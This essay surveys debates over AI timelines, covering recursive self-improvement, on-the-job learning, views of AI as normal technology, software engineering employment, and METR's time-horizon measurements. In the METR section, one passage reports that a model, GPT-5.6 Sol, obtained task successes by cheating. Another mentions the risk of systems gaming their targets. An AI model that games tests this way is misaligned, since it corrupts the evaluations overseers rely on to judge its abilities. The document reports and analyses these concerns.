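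The best reply to Naam is that r need not stay at its current value. His data come from a period when people still did much of the research, and by Amdahl's law the slow human parts limit the speed of the whole process. Smith quotes Patel as saying that AI already works at about ten times human speed and that automated researchers would work around the clock. Companies could also run very many of them, but in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) Naam doubts that large groups of agents dramatically increase capability.

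Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on how long experiments and training take. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on generation time, the time one generation of AI takes to build the next. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If every generation takes at least a month because training alone lasts that long, at most twelve fit into a year. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if generation time approaches zero rapidly. The paper also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never become infinite at a fixed date.

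Naam's argument therefore weakens the case for an unlimited explosion more than it weakens the AI Futures Project's forecast. An SAR could arrive in 2027 without runaway growth, and a large but temporary burst of progress might be enough to get from an SAR to TED-AI. Naam expects AI to progress "incredibly" fast compared with nearly any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

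### Expertise from outside the laboratory

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR examined only the automation of AI research. He had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings about Anthropic, but then decided that people were inferring too much from them. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research, so evidence of faster research brings both dates closer. People with long timelines usually reject that link because they expect the step to depend on things outside AI companies, such as the collection of data in other fields.

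An AI researcher can often compare two training methods on a small model within days, but a doctor has to wait a year to learn whether a drug harms the liver after a year of use. A negotiator may not find out whether a concession was wise until the contract comes up for renewal. If top experts get much of their skill from delayed outcomes like these, and nobody has recorded enough of them, a better learning algorithm will have too little data to learn from.

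This view can change a forecast a lot even when forecasters agree about research automation. Suppose someone thinks an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and that, if it does, TED-AI has only a 25% chance of following before the year ends. Their probability of TED-AI before 2028 is then 15%, compared with the AI Futures Project's 35–65%.

Tadepalli calls such a bottleneck "generally plausible" but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to enter the debate. He is more confident that METR's report gives nobody a reason to change their mind about it. That seems correct, because anyone who changed their forecast date for TED-AI in response to the report must already have believed that the last step was short.

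The most specific reply comes from a study that Patel commissioned. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes how he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Data explained more. But the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic examples, and people can do both without being experts in medicine or law.

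This is good evidence that AI researchers can get more out of existing text, but weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody has written down. To acquire that knowledge, AI would have to learn from far fewer examples, as Kokotajlo expects, or collect its own examples by doing the work.

### Learning on the job

At the company with the broken export button, an engineer who has been there six months knows which customers rely on the export, which tests fail for no good reason and which manager will object to a new file format. The engineer learned all this on the job. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can write notes and read them later, but when the session ends it loses anything it didn't write down.

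In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that this was a huge bottleneck and that AGI was therefore not around the corner. He thought that if it were solved, copies of one model could work in every job in the economy and pool what they learned, which might amount to a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. He expected a broken early version first, since companies release new methods quickly.

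In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) made another argument, based on what AI companies were buying. He noted that a supply chain of firms was building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would be "doomed" if a system that learned like a person were close. That doesn't strictly follow, because a company might pay for Excel training that brings in customers this year while also working on a better learner. But well-known researchers shared his general doubt. That autumn, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, estimated that AGI was a decade away.

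Amodei's answer about context windows does little for the engineer's knowledge of the manager, which nobody has written down.

### What changed Patel's mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

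Besides METR's report, he cited figures from inside the companies. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads had reached 26%, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Spending of that kind shows that researchers want the tools, but not how much faster the research went.

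Progress in mathematics impressed Patel more. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. He concluded that AI can go from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in fields where developers can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks AI research is such a field.

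The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of enquiry. Patel responded that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and often value a conjecture for the theory that grows out of it. An AI company mostly wants a method that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and can use one that nobody understands. A tireless search through combinations of known ideas would be well suited to finding such methods. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says people could have invented two years earlier.

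Patel stands by his claim about learning. He still says that models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, can't be his video editor. But he no longer thinks this has to hold up research. He now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects that progress to lead to models that can learn as people do.

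For that to work, the automated researchers need a target. The researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them. Patel suggested several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen (which pre-training already uses), how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that methods tend to spread beyond the tasks they were built for, citing the transformer, which researchers created for translation, and reasoning models, which they developed on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

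His measures are sensible, but none of them tests a model for as long as a job lasts. Testing whether a model improves over six months in an office could take six months, so automated researchers would need a shorter test that predicts the result to get quick feedback. Video games may provide that test. If they don't, learning on the job will be one of the abilities that an automated laboratory improves more slowly.

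### Whether language models are the wrong base

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, goes further than Patel ever did. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model learns physical regularities and cause and effect so that it can predict the results of an action.

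LeCun said in Seoul in October that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He pointed out that no company has built a robot that can do a task without training for it. Nor has any company built a level-5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. In late November IT之家 reported his claim that training on written data alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

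LeCun has for years used a calculation to quantify this idea. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison shows that text carries data much more slowly than vision, but it counts raw bytes, many of which are redundant because each moment of vision is mostly the same as the one before. People born blind also become intelligent with far less visual data, and developers now train the leading models on images as well as text.

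His predictions about particular limits have a mixed record. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. His remarks about robots and cars have held up better, but they are only indirectly relevant to TED-AI because its working test concerns remote jobs.

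Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a different objection on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people have written and have no goal in the world by which to judge whether an action turned out well. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly answers this, because it rewards a model for succeeding at a task such as fixing a bug. But the model usually stops learning this way once customers start to use it, so the remaining part of Sutton's objection is close to Patel's.

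Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, has made predictions that are easier to check. In 2022 he listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI already converts some research-level proofs, well before 2029, although Marcus could fairly answer that a language model working with a proof checker is the kind of hybrid he recommended. Erdil forecasts that robots will fold laundry in 2027, so Marcus's prediction about cooking looks safer for now.

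Even if LeCun is right that AI needs a different base from language models, language models might help to build it. He grants that they are good at programming and mathematics, and much of the work of inventing a new kind of AI is programming, mathematics and computer experiments. A language model that could do that research might design the world model he wants. To rule this out, he would have to show that finding a better design takes an understanding that language models can't acquire, and their success at mathematics has made that harder to argue.

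## The view that software engineering is more than code and will change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that AI will change the economy about as much as electricity did, and that this will take decades. They think the main limits on AI's effects come from companies, laws and habits, and that better models can't remove those limits. Their argument depends little on abilities that language models lack.

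Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. An Automated Coder (AC) in 2028 would therefore refute the thesis only if ordinary companies changed rapidly soon afterwards.

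### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effect into four stages. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give a way to measure each stage and list what slows it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
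| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of uplift | A capable model may still be an unreliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A benchmark score is evidence about the first stage only, and a count of users is weak evidence about the last. According to the slides, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that AI made each assisted hour about 25% more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

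Slow adoption can also hold back capability. In her debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises his argument that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before their developers can learn from the failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Software is a hard test of the theory because developers have adopted AI so quickly. In *The Future of Software Engineering with AI*, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for engineers, compares coding agents to mobile apps (Orosz, 2026). The airline Ryanair released its iPhone app in 2014, six years after app stores opened, whereas every company whose staff Orosz met at two industry events in February, including the tractor maker John Deere, was already rolling out agents. People who attend such events are probably keener on new tools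 than most, but Cal Newport also found, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, that most of the roughly 300 developers he surveyed had moved from writing code to instructing agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that using a tool isn't the same as reorganising work around it. A story from Orosz's events supports them. The chief technology officer of the software company Atlassian bought his own laptop to try Claude Code over the holidays, because corporate IT rules sometimes stop people from installing software.

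The two authors have become less dismissive of recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they said that AI researchers were nowhere close to it and that it wouldn't produce superintelligence, though they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In a keynote the next summer, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

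Kapoor and Narayanan don't apply the argument about slow adoption to misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything.

### Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

The older form of this argument comes from *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single technology would make programmers ten times as productive. Brooks called some of the difficulty of software accidental, meaning that it comes from the limits of current tools, such as a clumsy programming language. The rest is essential and comes from the problem itself, because someone has to work out exactly what the software should do. For the export button, remembering the command that writes a spreadsheet file is an accidental difficulty, while deciding whether the file should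 include customers who have closed their accounts is an essential one.

By Amdahl's law, removing accidental difficulty could make programmers ten times as productive only if that difficulty took up at least 90% of their work. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 paper reporting earlier studies' estimates that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. At those percentages, instant coding would make the whole job between 1.1 and 2.6 times as fast. Coding time is a rough measure of accidental difficulty, since engineers also settle essential questions while coding and face accidental difficulty in other tasks, such as configuring a server.

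*Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) connects Brooks to the computer scientist Peter Naur, who thought a project's lasting asset was its programmers' shared understanding of the problem and the solution. That understanding decays when the programmers leave, and it may not form if agents write the code and nobody studies it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe engineering as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People decide what to build, execute the design in code, then test the result, release it and take responsibility for it. AI has shortened the execution stage. Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, and agents can write verbose code, so the gap exaggerates how much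 useful coding went to waste. But the gap is still hard to explain if writing code was what held releases back.

The table sorts the work roughly by Brooks's distinction. Many activities contain both kinds of difficulty.

| Work | Main difficulty | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a clear description | Accidental | Most of it, at companies that have adopted them fully |
| Understanding existing code | Both | Explain it on request, which is the commonest use in one dataset of open-source developers |
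| Finding and fixing bugs | Both | Fix many well-described bugs, with weaker results on harder benchmarks |
| Reviewing and testing | Both | Write tests and comment on changes, usually with a person approving them |
| Releasing and operating software | Mostly accidental | Help to diagnose failures, but seldom run the whole process |
| Deciding what to build and what counts as good | Essential | Suggest options, while people choose |

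Agents therefore already do more than accidental work. An agent that reads customers' complaints and proposes leaving closed accounts out of the export has begun to deal with an essential difficulty, even if a person approves the proposal. Brooks's distinction still helps explain why faster typing has limited value, but it doesn't show that only people can handle the essential part.

Checking can require as much understanding as deciding. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent. It took the physicist's expertise to spot an invalid physical calculation that the code's numerical tests had missed.

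### Whether the outer layers will hold

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will delegate more decisions to AI. They argue that people will still have no less to decide, because a decision that any company can delegate no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They see no limit to this, because software keeps growing more complex.

That works only while there are harder decisions that people make better than AI does. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) says they have yet to hear why AI couldn't do any particular thing a person can, including managing other AIs. They propose paying people to let developers record them doing a job, then training on the recordings. This may fail for knowledge that people use without showing it, but theahura correctly identifies the disagreement, which is over how long people will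 make these decisions better than AI. That depends on capability, even though Narayanan and Kapoor say that capability isn't what protects the outer layers.

Accountability could still require people however good AI becomes, because a hospital may want a named person to answer for its software, and laws can require one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a choice that society can make and enforce. But they also defend human checking on the grounds that today's AI is too unreliable to go without it, and better AI could remove that reason. Requiring someone to be accountable also doesn't determine how many people a company needs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who can lift alone what once took a gang of labourers.

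### What practising engineers expect

Many engineers accept the distinction between coding and engineering. The engineer Addy Osmani writes in *The Factory Model* (2026) that coding has changed dramatically while software engineering "at its core, has not". Engineers disagree more about how much of the non-coding work AI agents will take over.

*We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026), by the developer Laurie Voss, goes furthest in expecting agents to take over work beyond coding. Voss thinks agents are currently mediocre at nearly everything that comes after writing the code, but sees no structural reason they will stay that way. They would take over review and maintenance first, then releasing software and scaling it for more users. People might still decide what customers want and define what "good" means. They might also still be needed to make software delightful, though Voss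 is less sure of that. Voss presents this as an assumption behind a ten-year forecast and cites rising benchmark scores as support. The main bug-fixing benchmark is nearly saturated, but the best scores on harder versions were around 59% in September.

Voss and the Princeton researchers both expect people to keep deciding what to build, but they disagree about delivery. If Voss is right, a company will eventually let agents approve and run ordinary software, and the engineer's job will shrink to deciding what to build.

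For now, supervising agents takes a lot of effort. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the developer Simon Willison as saying that he is mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from overseeing them. Engineers still use them. Of the engineers Orosz spoke to in San Francisco, only one was still resisting. That engineer writes low-level code for devices, more than half of it by hand, but agents were writing a growing share.

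Around 20 engineering leaders told Orosz that their teams were shrinking. At a 200-year-old agricultural company, teams of six to ten were becoming teams of three or four. Atlassian's technology chief said teams there were not necessarily getting smaller, but some produced two to five times as much. Smaller teams don't have to mean fewer engineers, because a company can use the people it frees to start more teams.

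### Whether cheaper software means more engineers

How many engineers the industry needs depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI halves both the labour in each piece of software and its price. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, people buy about 2.8 times as much software, and the industry needs 1.4 times as many engineers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much, and the industry needs about 30% fewer engineers.

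Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly elastic. They contrast software with food. People can eat only so much, so farm machinery reduced the number of farm workers, but the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold. Voss calls demand practically infinite and cites as evidence the websites of dentists and schools, which are bad mainly because their owners can't afford better ones.

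History supports the argument so far. According to DeLong's *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the US had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and 2.25 million software developers and 250,000 programmers in 2025. The total grew fivefold, while the number of programmers, who have the narrower job of mostly writing code to someone else's design, halved. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* describes a similar pattern on the web, where tools let people make simple sites without coding and successful sites then became more complex.

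In all these cases, though, extra software needed extra people. The calculation assumes that each piece of software still takes half as much human labour as before. If agents eventually do nearly all the work, demand could grow enormously without creating jobs. The demand argument therefore depends on the sandwich argument, and can't replace it if agents take over the outer layers too.

Demand also differs between markets. The GitHub study found that mobile app use didn't rise when developers released more apps. Narayanan and Kapoor think business software has much more room to grow, because companies still do many tasks by hand.

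The new software might also come from people who aren't engineers. Malo and colleagues examine whether customers will build tools instead of buying them, counting the cost of writing, checking, hosting and maintaining a tool and of its possible failures. In a McKinsey survey they cite, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. But nobody verified how much spending this replaced, and purchased software gained share in US investment. Narayanan and Kapoor bet against a large shift to amateurs, noting that people expected the same from the programming languages FORTRAN and COBOL.

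### What the job figures can show

US employment of software engineers is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI, according to a Federal Reserve study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The estimate depends on a guess about how employment would have grown without AI, and it leaves out the self-employed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some of the missing employees have started businesses, which is plausible but unmeasured.

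Younger workers have done worse. Voss reports an August update from Stanford researchers, who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Employers were hiring fewer young workers rather than dismissing more. Young workers did worse in jobs that rely on written-down knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge learned by doing. *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) cites a Harvard study of 62 million workers in which junior developer employment fell by 9–10% within six quarters of a company adopting generative AI, while senior employment barely changed. But a company may adopt AI at the same time as it decides to cut costs, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

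Osmani also mentions rising interest rates and the correction after companies hired heavily during the pandemic. Both began around 2022, before AI tools were widespread. The investment firm SignalFire reports that entry-level hiring at big technology companies has fallen 65% since 2019, but these other causes make that figure hard to interpret. Vivek Haldar, who blogs about software, points out that when the Stanford paper controls for other influences, the decline in young people's employment begins in 2024 rather than late 2022. The later date fits the spread of useful coding tools better, but he thinks it doesn't rule out the other causes. He also warns that the number of juniors with jobs can keep falling for a while after new openings recover.

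The pattern by seniority fits the sandwich, because companies used to hire juniors mainly to execute clear instructions. It fits the faster forecasts equally well, since agents advancing toward senior work would start with the same tasks. A fall in junior hiring can't distinguish the two, but evidence of agents progressing into senior work would. Srinivasa Desikan (2026) adds in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that the developers who benefit tend to be senior and in the Global North, so a healthy US average can hide losses elsewhere.

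Announced layoffs are weaker evidence. In February, Block, the company behind Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs and its founder cited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. New York asks companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May only one, Nespresso, had ticked the box, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though companies may under-report. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives for *Harvard Business Review*, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they had already put to use.

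### Adoption and profits

Most developers now use AI, but their employers haven't necessarily reorganised around it. At an event Orosz attended, Laura Tacho, who studies developer productivity, presented data from DX in which 92% of developers used AI coding assistants at least once a month. By their own estimate, they saved about four hours a week, a tenth of a 40-hour week. The 92% figure measures only adoption, and includes both developers who ask for help once a month and those who work through agents all day.

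Tacho cited an MIT study from July 2025 that found far fewer companies used AI in production than tried it in a pilot, and far fewer still tied it to profit. Narayanan and Kapoor quote J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who asks companies preparing supposedly AI-driven layoffs whether they have a mature AI application ready to fill in for the workers. He says that nine times out of ten they don't. But the MIT study predates today's agents, and profit can stay flat even when a tool works well. Competitors that all save money may pass the savings on to customers, and fees for AI can use up what a company saves on labour.

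Averages also combine very different companies. Tacho said that some organisations using AI had twice as many incidents affecting customers, while others had half as many. She thinks AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. If so, many firms will have to fix their management before they benefit from AI.

Leading AI companies face fewer of these obstacles when they automate their own work. They build the tools, their employees are eager to use them, and they can change their procedures without waiting for customers or regulators. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore good evidence against sudden change across the economy, but much weaker evidence against an AC or a Superhuman AI Researcher inside one of those companies.

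## How far the growth in task length can be projected

The forecasts of an Automated Coder (AC) within about two years grew out of one chart, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates. How reliably that trend can be extended depends on how METR measures time horizons and on whether a task that takes a person a month is just a longer version of one that takes a day.

### How METR measures a time horizon

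*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast, takes 8 hours.

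METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, it counts as a 2-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt is a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. It gives the probability of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

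p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the passes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task, 40% on a 24-hour task and 20% on a task of three working weeks. The last figure is an extrapolation, since METR's set had no task longer than 30 hours.

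The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't work for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task must also be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

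### The measurements so far

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set to 228, increased the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, and remeasured 14 models. On the expanded set, horizons had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Malo and colleagues calculated almost the same doubling time, 129 days, in October.

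Some of the faster growth came from the change of tasks, so the growth rate a forecaster uses depends partly on the set of tasks behind it. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

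| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The intervals widen because few tasks remained that the best models failed. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored successes that the model had obtained by cheating.

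METR has since built harder tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published a new round of measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Task length therefore kept growing beyond what the old tests could measure.

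The new tests also include work that calls for judgement, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, and a week-long horizon on checkable tasks evidently doesn't mean a model can do it well.

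### A work-month and a work-year

Going from 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7. The starting date in the table is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 24 months: April 2028 | 49 months: May 2030 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 14.5 months: mid-2027 | 30 months: October 2028 |
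| 3.6 months (November update) | 12 months: April 2027 | 25 months: May 2028 |

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues did this calculation and projected that AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person one work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. Either of the faster growth rates now puts that date more than a year before late 2028.

An error of a factor of two in the starting point shifts the projected dates by only one doubling time. At the 4.3-month rate, starting from the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview (8.5 hours) delays every date by four months, and starting from the top (55 hours) brings every date forward by almost eight. If the starting point is instead a 40-hour week in November 2026, task length would reach a work-month in July or August 2027 at the two faster rates and in February 2028 at the slow one.

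An error in the growth rate shifts the projected dates more, and the shift grows the further ahead the projection goes. At the slow rate, AI reaches tasks that take a person a month of work less than a year later than at the 4.3-month rate, but it reaches tasks that take a year of work about a year and a half later. All the dates assume that the rate stays constant, that an hour of human time means the same thing at every task length, and that success on METR's tasks carries over to real ones.

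### How well human hours measure difficulty

METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are expert estimates. Across the whole set, 29% of task lengths are such estimates, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Timing people is not very exact either. In March, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks that look longest tend to be those whose length somebody overestimated, so the best models get credit for longer tasks than they completed. Correcting for this might cut the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

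Another flaw has the opposite effect. METR ignores the times of people who failed, and nearly half of the timed attempts at the largest group of tasks in the 2025 study failed. A task that many skilled people fail is harder than it appears from the times of those who succeed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28–47%.

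Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can also change a model's score considerably. The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 without the roughly 15% of tasks that METR had published, mostly because the model did so well on a few public problems in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that type of problem.

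Most of these flaws affect the estimated time horizons much more than their growth rate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The one bias he could not test might change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times would make those tasks look shorter than they are and compress the top of the scale.

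Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal steps in ability. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and used METR's data on 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty from which systems passed it. Difficulty did rise by roughly the same amount with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

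The flat stretch affects the choice of growth rate because the trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes. The models that followed it crossed the flat stretch early, so their time horizons grew a lot for little extra ability. However, when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into hours, the plot matched METR's chart almost exactly after rescaling. They don't dispute the exponential trend. In their account, AI's ability on these tasks has grown steadily, and METR's straight-line assumption happened to smooth out the kink.

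Nobody knows how a task's length relates to its difficulty for an AI beyond about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should stay straight. If a month-long task is barely harder for an AI than a week-long one, time horizons will grow very quickly. If coordinating a month of work takes something new, they will grow slowly, even if the models improve as fast as before. METR's longer tasks should begin to show which is the case. Work-year tasks are harder to measure, because timing one person on one of them would take nearly as much paid labour as the whole 2025 study, whose 800 or so timed attempts took 2,529 hours in all.

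### From test tasks to a company's own work

The people METR times are new to each task. For the 2025 study, METR also compared contractors with the maintainers of its own code on real changes to it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. By that measure, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to one to three hours of work by someone who knows the codebase. If the ratio stays the same, the projected dates are delayed by 10 to 18 months, assuming the horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

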